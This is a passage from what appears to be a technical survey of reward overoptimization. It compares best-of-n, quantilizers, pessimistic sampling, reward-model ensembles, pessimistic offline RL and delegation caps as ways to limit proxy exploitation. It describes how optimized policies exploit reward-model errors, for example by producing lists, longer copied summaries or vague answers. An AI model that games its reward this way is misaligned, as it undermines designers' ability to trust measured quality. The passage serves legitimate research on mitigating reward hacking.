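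The comparison changes when both methods have the same KL divergence from the base distribution. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats, the same as a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 37 options. For normally distributed scores, best-of-100 has the higher expected proxy score (2.51 compared with 2.31), but the quantilizer limits expected hidden harm to 37 times that of the base distribution, compared with 100 times for best-of-100. The quantilizer also requires a cut-off score, which the designer must estimate from a large sample. It can then draw options until one passes, which takes 1/q draws on average.

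### Coverage and the regret of best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues ask how close best-of-n can come to a better policy π\* when the reward model is imperfect. Their answer depends on ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses to a given prompt, and on how well those responses cover the ones π\* would give. They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the average of π\*(y)/π_base(y) over responses from π\*, which equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π\* from π_base. A higher C means poorer coverage. For example, if the base policy answers correctly 20% of the time and π\* is the base policy conditioned on answering correctly, C is 5.

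No method of choosing can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. For any method, some true reward and some reward model with that error produce at least this much regret. The bound for best-of-n is larger. Apart from constants and logarithms, when rewards lie between 0 and R, it is

regret ≤ R · C/n + ε√n.

The first term covers the risk that none of the n draws is as good as a response from π\*, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers errors in the reward model. Since best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, the mean squared error on its choices is at most nε², so the average error is at most ε√n.

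With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls to about 0.19 near n = 160 and climbs back to 1 at n = 10,000. For comparison, ε√C is 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems the regret itself eventually grows with n, and that in some problems no choice of n reduces it below the order of ε^(2/3). As ε shrinks, ε^(2/3) falls more slowly than the limit for the best method, which is proportional to ε.

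Best-of-n does better if no response is much more likely under π\* than under the base policy. Let C_max be the largest value of π\*(y)/π_base(y). The first term of the bound shrinks as exp(−n/C_max), and with a well-chosen n the regret is about ε√C_max. When π\* is the base policy restricted to correct answers, the ratio is the same for all of them, so C_max equals C and best-of-n is nearly optimal. C_max can be far larger than C when π\* makes a few rare responses much more likely.

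### A rule that does not degrade with more samples

In best-of-n, n sets both how many responses the designer can examine and how strongly the method selects for a high score. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method called inference-time pessimism, which aims for the policy that is optimal under the chi-squared penalty described earlier. The method works on a frozen model in three steps.

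1. Draw N responses, score them, and find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1. The designer sets β, the weight on the penalty.
2. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), scaled so that the highest possible score is always accepted.
3. Return the first response accepted. If N draws produce none, return one more draw from the base policy.

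Drawing more responses brings the result closer to the target policy but does not change the target. The regret bound, again apart from constants, is

regret ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

At β = ε/√C all three terms are equal, and the regret matches, up to a constant, the lower limit for any method. In the example above, this takes a few hundred draws, before logarithmic factors. Rejection sampling from the optimal policy under a KL penalty could take about exp(R/β) draws, which is impractical for a small β. True value can still decline with N if it starts above the bound, but the bound does not get worse.

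The right β depends on C and ε, which the designer rarely knows. Best-of-n cannot always reach this level of regret even if the designer knows both.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH), and maths and chemistry exam questions (MMLU), using the small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base policy. They sampled up to 8,192 responses per question and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

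The comparison favoured pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for it and left n fixed. They suggest that best-of-n did well because answers were either right or wrong, which makes C_max equal to C. They expect a clearer difference when graders also judge the quality of a proof.

### Softer selection and the choice of n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). Here λ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and as λ grows with n fixed, it approaches best-of-n. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight 1/λ.

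That limit can be poor. In the refund example, with unlimited draws, true value peaks at about 1.67, near λ = 0.3, compared with 2.55 for the quantilizer and 2.18 for best-of-n. A λ high enough to make curt replies rare also makes false promises common, because they have the highest score.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If each score is replaced by its rank between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal trade-off between average rank and KL divergence. The designer can vary μ continuously, unlike a fixed n, which must be a whole number. The expected number of samples is μ + 1, so the expected hidden cost is at most μ + 1 times the base policy's.

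They also give a condition for the best n. Let V(u) be the average true value of responses whose proxy score has rank u. Best-of-n chooses rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and setting the derivative of expected true value with respect to n to zero gives

∫ V(u) · (1 + n · log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

In soft best-of-n with scores replaced by ranks, sharpening the choice raises true value until rank and true value have zero covariance among the responses currently chosen. The HedgeTune algorithm solves for this point using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The designer can get the true scores once, for example from a judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

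Like other checks on a sample, this method can miss an error as rare as the earlier glitch, which would make the tuned n far too high. True value can also change direction more than once as n increases, so the designer should inspect the whole estimated curve before accepting a solution.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring responses. When they reversed it for the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preferences from a gold reward model, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. A well-chosen λ kept the gold score at its peak in cases where it rose and then fell under best-of-n. The best λ was zero when the proxy disagreed with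 the gold model from the start.

### Adding noise to the scores

*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds random noise to each proxy score before selecting the option with the highest noisy score. The first aim is to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since noise hides the influence of any one person's data. When the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution of scale σ, this method is exactly soft best-of-n with λ = 1/σ.

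The hacking gap is the average amount by which the reward model overrates the chosen response. If the reward model's error is normal with variance s² and independent of true value, the gap under best-of-n grows without limit as n increases. Under noisy selection, the gap approaches s²/σ, because reweighting a normal distribution by exp(x/σ) shifts its mean by its variance divided by σ. With s = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the chosen response is overrated by at most 0.5 on average, however many responses the designer draws.

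A bounded gap does not guarantee higher true value. With independent normal errors, true value never falls as n grows, so noise makes selection less effective but not harmful. Limiting n can therefore raise true value only if the errors have a different form. The bound of s²/σ then no longer applies, and a rare response with a very high score can still dominate, as it can under any KL penalty.

Jain and colleagues tested the method in a set-up modelled on that of Huang and colleagues, with 4,096 responses per question. In 4 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, best-of-n was less accurate than the base policy, while noisy selection was more accurate than it. In seven of the other eight, noisy selection improved accuracy less than best-of-n did. Averaged over all 12, accuracy rose by 2.0% with best-of-n, 3.7% with noisy selection and 5.5% with inference-time pessimism without noise.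 In every combination, the accuracy of pessimism without noise was at most 0.2 percentage points below that of best-of-n.

These averages depend heavily on experimental details. On MMLU, Jain and colleagues found that best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter reward model lowered accuracy by 13%, while Huang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by 25% with a reward model of the same name and twice as many responses.

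## Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Unlike a cap on n or a KL penalty, a pessimistic method accounts for how reliable each score is. It lowers each score according to its uncertainty, and the optimizer then maximizes the lowered score. The chi-squared penalty and pessimistic best-of-n do this indirectly by treating responses that are rare under the base policy as uncertain. A designer can also estimate the uncertainty directly by training more than one reward model.

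### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Their scores tend to be similar for responses like those in the training data and to differ for others. Suppose three reward models score three summaries of the same text.

| Summary | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.1 × variance | True value |
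|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Detailed | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 6 |
| Garbled | 1 | 2 | 18 | 7 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Ranking by the mean selects the garbled summary because of one outlying score. Ranking by the minimum avoids it but selects the plain summary, since one model scores the detailed one too low. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean selects the detailed summary, the best of the three, for any λ between about 0.02 and 0.37. If all three models scored the garbled summary at 18, every rule would select it.

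Pessimism can change the ranking only if the members disagree more about some options than about others. When five members' scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their minimum is on average 1.16σ below their mean. If σ is the same for every option, taking the minimum lowers all the scores equally on average and gives no protection.

### Early tests on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward-model experiments with ensembles of five proxy reward models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels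 to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the best-of-n gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% with noisy ones. As n grew, the gold score did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or penalizing variance, but it did decline when they were averaged and the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the largest n, so where a single model's gold score had already peaked, a smaller n would have recovered part of the difference.

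In reinforcement learning, maximizing the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing variance among its members reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty. A KL weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when training maximized their mean reward, but by only 20% with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that only some members overrated.

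Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

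Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each ensemble member's scores can be shifted by a different constant. The minimum across members then means little. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the scores for each pair of responses centred near zero.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked best. In best-of-64 on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the base policy's 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter reward model made the choice. This rose to 87.3% when the choice was based on the mean score of five models that shared pretraining, and to 90.0% with the mean of five separately pretrained models. Using the minimum score of the separately pretrained models gave 88.3%. Across the best-of-n experiments, the mean was usually at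 or near the top, so most of the improvement came from averaging out errors and little from pessimism.

The next table shows the larger model's average score for a chat assistant after reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models.

| Weight on KL penalty | Single model | Mean, shared pretraining | Mean, separate pretraining | Mean minus standard deviation, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
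| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Separate pretraining allowed a lighter KL penalty and raised the peak score, but lightening the penalty further still lowered the score. With larger reward models, the scores of separately pretrained ensembles did not fall in this way. These figures may be too favourable, because the larger model learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. With a different language model as the judge, more cases showed a decline in quality as KL divergence grew.

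### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also found faults that the ensembles did nothing to prevent, since all the members rewarded them. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant responses were lists, but after training on an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has less in it to get wrong.

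We can write member i's error on a response as b + eᵢ, where b is common to all members and the eᵢ are independent with variance σ². The average of k members has error b plus noise of variance σ²/k, so adding members reduces the noise but leaves b unchanged. The variance among members estimates σ² and does not depend on b, so a variance penalty does not correct for b either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: if the members share a bias, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

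Optimization makes errors shared by an ensemble's members more likely to matter. Ensembles estimate uncertainty fairly well for responses that are hard to classify but underestimate it far from the training data, where similar networks extrapolate in similar ways. Coste and colleagues' ensembles could look very effective despite shared pretraining because random seeds and mislabelled pairs caused much of the error in their experiments.

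### How much to subtract

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. Let p be the distribution of a response's possible rewards, such as the members' scores. An imagined adversary may replace p with any distribution Q, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The adversary's best choice is Q proportional to p · exp(−r/β), which gives the response an effective score of

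−β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β falls to zero. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

If the policy also has a KL penalty of weight β, each member on its own would multiply a response's base probability by exp(rᵢ/β), before rescaling. The formula uses the harmonic mean of these multipliers, whereas averaging the scores is equivalent to using their geometric mean. The harmonic mean of five multipliers is at most five times the smallest, so a single low score is enough to keep the combined multiplier low. The corresponding combined score exceeds the lowest score by at most β · log 5, or 0.16 at β = 0.1.

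The variance penalty is exact only for normal distributions. In the example with three summaries, λ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 5. The exact formula gives the garbled summary a score of 3.4, but the variance penalty gives it 0.9, which is lower than the score from any of the three models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even their variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members.

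Hahami and colleagues propose setting λ to 1/(2β) instead of tuning it. At a KL weight β of 0.01, λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues got good results in reinforcement learning with λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but they ran no experiments, so their proposed value is untested.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among value estimates and among simulated annotators. On a 10 × 10 grid with traps that gave misleading rewards, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm. The evidence for the method is weak, because the agent probably seldom reached the goal. Reaching it was worth 10, but the agent's average reward was only 1.23 per episode. The method also makes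 uncertain actions with negative values look better instead of worse, because dividing −4 by 2 gives −2.

### Training a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model and report that it needs no KL penalty. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n's choices − average score of reference responses) + w · (error in predicting the preference data).

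At each step, best-of-n picks responses using the current reward model, and the update lowers their scores. The last term, weighted by w, keeps the model consistent with people's recorded choices, so scores fall mainly where those choices don't determine them.

Xu and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter language model compared the results with human-written summaries.

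| Reward model and training | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary, no KL penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic, with KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic, no KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse, and adding a KL penalty only lowered its win rate. Without the penalty, however, it finished just 0.6 percentage points ahead of ordinary training with a KL penalty. Its advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. On that task, the model that had labelled the preferences also judged the results.

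The theory behind the method does not explain its success at 114 nats. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers policies that best-of-n can produce. The fine-tuning used n = 64, for which best-of-n moves at most 3.2 nats from the base policy. The theorem does not rule out overrated responses further away. In the experiments, which covered two tasks with small models, training did not find harmful ones.

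### When pessimism has a guarantee

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give conditions under which pessimism provably helps. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a reward model, picks the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable. The pessimistic version keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. This yields a lower confidence bound on the policy's value:

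estimated value − f · ‖φ(π) − v‖.

Here φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector, v is a fixed reference vector, and f is the radius of the confidence region. The distance ‖·‖ gives more weight to feature differences that appear in few of the comparisons in the data.

With d features and n comparisons, the policy with the highest lower bound has regret at most proportional to √(d/n) times this distance for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover the best policy well, but not the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in one problem with four options, maximum likelihood has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks as 1/√n.

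A smaller example shows how maximum likelihood can fail however much data there is. Let options A, B and C be worth 0, 1 and −1. People compare A with B thousands of times but C with A only once. They prefer one option to another with probability σ(difference in value), where σ is the sigmoid function, so C has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score allowed, because C has no recorded losses, and the optimizer chooses C. More comparisons of A with B do not help. A pessimistic optimizer chooses B, because the lower confidence bound for C is still low after one comparison.

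If C's true value is 2, the advantage reverses. The table shows each approach's expected regret. An optimistic optimizer uses the upper end of the confidence interval.

| True value of C | Pessimistic (chooses B) | Maximum likelihood | Optimistic (chooses C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that this conflict is general. With a fixed set of data, no pessimistic, neutral or optimistic rule does best on every problem. This is compatible with the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, which is weak when the data barely cover the best option, as when C is worth 2.

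A designer therefore needs some idea of how good the uncertain options are and how many there are. If C is equally likely to be worth −1 or 2, maximum likelihood has the lowest average regret in the table. But suppose there are 100 such options, each compared with A once, and only one is worth 2 and the rest −1. About 27 of the bad ones win their comparison, so maximum likelihood picks the good one only about 3% of the time. Its expected regret is 2.9, while that of pessimism is still 1. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses that nobody has judged, which favours pessimism if most of those with high scores are overrated.

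The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues assume that the reward model can represent the true reward. They therefore cover errors from limited data but not errors from anything the reward model leaves out, as with the guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization.

### Agents trained on the wrong reward

Pessimism can produce good behaviour even when the reward is useless. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try anything new, and its algorithms are usually pessimistic about actions missing from the record. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on simulated robots.

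The table shows the average number of steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, that two of these robots took before falling. The hopper has one leg and the walker has two. Li and colleagues prove that the ATAC algorithm is pessimistic enough for their theory. They give no such proof for CQL, a popular algorithm. For a fair comparison, all four reward columns use records from which the researchers had removed the steps where the robot fell.

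| Record and algorithm | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions, ATAC | 22 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium quality, ATAC | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker, medium quality, ATAC | 840 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, medium quality, CQL | 840 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

ATAC's agents stayed upright far longer than the recorded hoppers, whichever reward they were trained on. On these three records they also generally scored well on the true reward, which includes forward speed, and in a few cases beat agents trained on it. CQL's agents fell early even when trained on the true reward, so the wrong rewards do not explain the failure. When the falls were left in the record, CQL's walker trained on the true reward lasted 991 steps.

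The good behaviour comes from the algorithm's penalty on leaving the recorded data, combined with a bias in that data. Suppose each upright step scores −1 under the negated reward and the discount factor is 0.99, so that staying upright forever is worth −100. An ordinary agent would learn to fall at once, since that ends the episode and stops the losses. In the offline setting the data contains no falls, so a pessimistic algorithm must assume the worst about what follows one. If it values the unknown at −200, the best policy is to stay upright.

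Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it is given while staying within the recorded states and actions over the long run. They call this the survival instinct. It differs from imitation, because copying recorded actions one at a time can still lead to unrecorded states later. In their grid example, the true reward is 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava, and a recording ends early if the agent touches lava. A pessimistic agent reached the key with each of three wrong rewards, while an agent that imitated the recordings failed.

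Staying within the record helps only if it tends to produce good behaviour. Li and colleagues call a record positively biased when every policy that stays within it and does well on the wrong reward also comes close to the best possible true value. Hopper records have this bias because a fall ends the episode, so longer episodes have higher true reward. Records of a near-perfect policy have it too, since staying within them requires acting almost perfectly. In robot-arm tasks, they created the bias by ending each successful recording with a signal that the goal had been reached, and the algorithms treat this signal as a state that lasts forever. ATAC agents trained with wrong rewards then usually succeeded about as often as imitators, or more often.

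Without the bias, the effect mostly disappears. The "half-cheetah" robot runs for 1,000 steps in every episode, so an episode's length does not indicate its quality. Except on records from an expert, agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Records that mix many policies also caused problems. On one such set, hoppers trained with ATAC stayed upright for over 900 steps with each wrong reward, but agents trained on the true reward generally scored higher. There were many ways to stay upright, and the wrong rewards did not favour the ones that moved forward quickly.

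For each record and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues also used the true reward to set the degree of pessimism, choosing the one that scored best on it in trial runs. A designer with only the wrong reward could not tune pessimism this way, and too little pessimism would leave the agent free to pursue the wrong reward.

Pessimism of this kind makes the agent depend less on the reward and more on the recorded data. More varied data raise the best performance an agent can reach with a correct reward, but they also increase the harm a wrong reward can do. If the data are biased against what the designer wants, even the correct reward may not produce good behaviour, so relabelling the data with a better reward may not help. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training agents on wrong rewards as a control. If these agents do as well as agents trained on the true reward, the data and the pessimism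 explain the result.

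## Removing options from the choice set

A designer can forbid some options and let the optimizer choose freely among the rest. A pessimistic optimizer, by contrast, can still choose any option whose lowered score is high enough. A ban requires only a list of what is allowed, unlike a limit on a measured quantity or a constraint learned from behaviour.

### Delegating to a biased expert

Economists have studied lists of permitted actions since Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). A principal has to rely on an agent who knows more but has slightly different aims. The principal cannot base the agent's pay on the choice made, and can only decide which actions to permit.

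In the standard case, the agent observes a state θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but the principal does not. The principal wants the action a to equal θ and loses (a − θ)². The agent wants the action to be higher by b and loses (a − θ − b)². The agent's objective is therefore a proxy for the principal's, with a constant error of b in the preferred action. An example is a department head who knows what a project needs but always wants a slightly larger budget.

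With full discretion the agent chooses θ + b, and the principal loses b² in every state. Suppose the principal forbids actions above a cap c. For θ below c − b, the cap makes no difference. For higher θ, the agent chooses c and the principal loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all states gives an expected loss of

L(c) = b² · (c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3.

The derivative, b² − (1 − c)², is zero at c = 1 − b, where the loss is b² − (4/3)b³. This holds for b up to 1/2. With no discretion, the principal's best fixed action is 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12.

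| Bias b | Best cap | States where the cap binds | Loss, full discretion | Loss, best cap | Loss, no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The cap binds for θ between 1 − 2b and 1. The average state in that range is 1 − b, which is the capped action, so the agent's errors there average zero. The cap does not work by targeting the largest errors, because without it the agent overshoots by the same amount in every state.

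Banning actions anywhere but the top of the range does not help. If the principal bans a band of width 2d in the middle, an agent who wanted one of those actions moves to the nearer edge, which is lower half the time and higher otherwise. The average overshoot is still b, and the expected squared error in those states rises by d²/3. Banning the lowest actions only pushes the agent further up. When the highest actions are banned, an agent who wanted one of them can only move down.

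As b grows, the best cap falls and binds more often, but some discretion remains worthwhile until b reaches 0.5. For b between about 0.29 and 0.5, full discretion is worse than none, and the best cap is better than both.

The principal can benefit from a cap without knowing b exactly. For b up to 1/3, a cap based on an estimate b̂ lowers the expected loss whenever b̂ is less than 2b. Even a cap at 1, which forbids only actions that are too high in every state, gives half of the possible improvement. But if b is 0.1 and b̂ is 0.25, the expected loss rises from 0.0100 without a cap to 0.0120.

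The principal needs a cap only because the agent would respond to a more direct correction. With b = 0.25, an agent who chooses 0.6 reveals that θ is 0.35, but if the principal then reduced the action to 0.35, agents would learn to ask for more. If an optimizer does not anticipate the correction, the designer can do better than a cap by subtracting b from every choice, which loses nothing.

*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extends the analysis to a much wider range of preferences. It shows that the best set of permitted actions is a single interval when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. When they are not, the principal can sometimes do better by forbidding intermediate actions. Suppose the agent is too cautious and wants the action 0.5 + 0.2 · (θ − 0.5), which always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The loss under full discretion is then 0.053,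 and no single interval does better. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent chooses 0.75 exactly when θ is above one half, and the loss falls to 0.021.

In practice, a principal may be unable to commit to a rule. In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2004) study a long-lived principal with a series of short-lived agents. The best arrangements resemble those in real organizations, including centralized decisions and discretion up to a threshold. Threshold delegation is optimal when the agents' bias is small.

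### Choice sets without hackable proxies

The cap reduces the harm from one known kind of error. An unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it, guarantees more, because no switch between permitted policies can raise the proxy and lower true value. If every randomized policy is permitted, only constant rewards and proxies that rank every policy correctly are unhackable.

In the space of occupancy measures, let p and t be the unit vectors along which the expected proxy and the expected true reward rise fastest, and let φ be the angle between them. A small step in the direction p − t changes the proxy in proportion to 1 − cos φ and true value in proportion to −(1 − cos φ), so the proxy rises and true value falls unless φ is zero. Such a step is possible whenever the permitted set contains some policy and all policies near it.

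Many natural restrictions leave such a region. Skalse and colleagues show that permitting only policies whose value is within some margin of the best makes no difference, and neither does permitting only policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state.

A finite list of policies has no such region. Suppose a library can adopt one of three timetables, A, B or C, with true values of 3, 2 and 1. A proxy that scores A at 1 and the others at 0 is unhackable, because only a switch to A raises it. If the library can also choose at random each week, the proxy becomes hackable. Moving from B to a lottery that picks A 20% of the time and C otherwise raises the proxy from 0 to 0.2 and lowers true value from 2 to 1.4. A proxy with scores of 10, 1 and 0 ranks all three timetables correctly, but the same move raises it from 1 to 2.

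Which random mixtures are allowed also matters. If the library may use A alone or any mixture of B and C, the first proxy remains unhackable, because every mixture of B and C scores 0. Some proxies are therefore unhackable on some infinite choice sets.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative. The ranking of every pair of policies reverses along the way, and the first pair to reverse must tie beforehand. At that tie, the reward no longer distinguishes between the two policies, but it has not reversed the ranking of any pair.

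*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small error in the theorem. The original version requires only two policies with different occupancy measures. But a proxy can only rank two policies correctly, reverse their order, or give them equal scores, in which case it is constant. The occupancy measures must therefore not all lie on one line, which requires at least three policies.

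The theorem shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may still be hackable. In the earlier cleaning example, rewarding only the attic is hackable even when the robot has only eight possible plans. The designer also cannot always choose which distinction to drop. Skalse and colleagues examine a problem with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, where only 12 of the 24 possible rankings correspond to any reward function. For one of those rankings, no reward function ties the middle two policies while keeping the rest of the order.

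A smaller set of policies makes the guarantee easier to obtain but weaker. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of unhackability to a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy. Unhackability then means that if the new policy has the higher proxy score, its true value is at least as high as the reference policy's. This guarantee helps a designer decide whether to replace the reference policy, but it does not cover any other policy that training might produce.

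Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value as a problem, although an optimizer is unlikely to find such a policy by accident. The definition also ignores the size of the loss, so a proxy counts as hackable whether the designer could lose a trivial amount or everything.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes size into account for a different kind of proxy, a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions. On any set of policies that contains a region of the kind described above, two models that are neither constant nor equivalent in their rankings must reverse some pair. However, small reversals may be tolerable. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for any state and action. No pair of policies can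 be reversed by more than ε in both models if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

With ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ = 0.01 and 101 steps when δ = 0.0001, so a hundredfold improvement in the model allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. A horizon below √(ε/δ) is a simpler, stricter condition that is also sufficient. This limit is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

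The paper also reports that finite sets offer no matching guarantee for world models, but its counterexample is harmless. One of its three policies earns the full reward in both states, another earns it in one state, and the third never earns it. Every possible model ranks them correctly, in that order, so no unexploitable pair with different rankings exists.

### Portfolios built on estimated returns

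Harry Markowitz's standard method for dividing money among assets finds the weights with the best trade-off between average return and variance. The investor has to estimate both from limited past returns, so the optimizer works with a proxy and gives extra weight to assets whose estimates are too favourable.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compares optimized portfolios with the rule of putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets. The 2006 draft, *1/N*, gives an example with two assets that both have an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and whose correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimizer puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling the second asset short (borrowing it and selling it).

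The next table adds the outcome for each portfolio. A ban on short sales moves everything into the first asset.

| Portfolio | First asset | Second asset | Estimated return | Actual average return | Actual volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 635% | −535% | 14.4% | 8% | 25.9% |
| No short sales | 100% | 0% | 9.0% | 8% | 20.0% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 8.5% | 8% | 19.9% |

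The ban removes nearly all of the harm, even though the optimizer still uses the wrong estimate. If the first asset's return really were 9%, the ban would lower the portfolio's return per point of volatility from 0.55 points to 0.45.

### Why a wrong constraint can reduce risk

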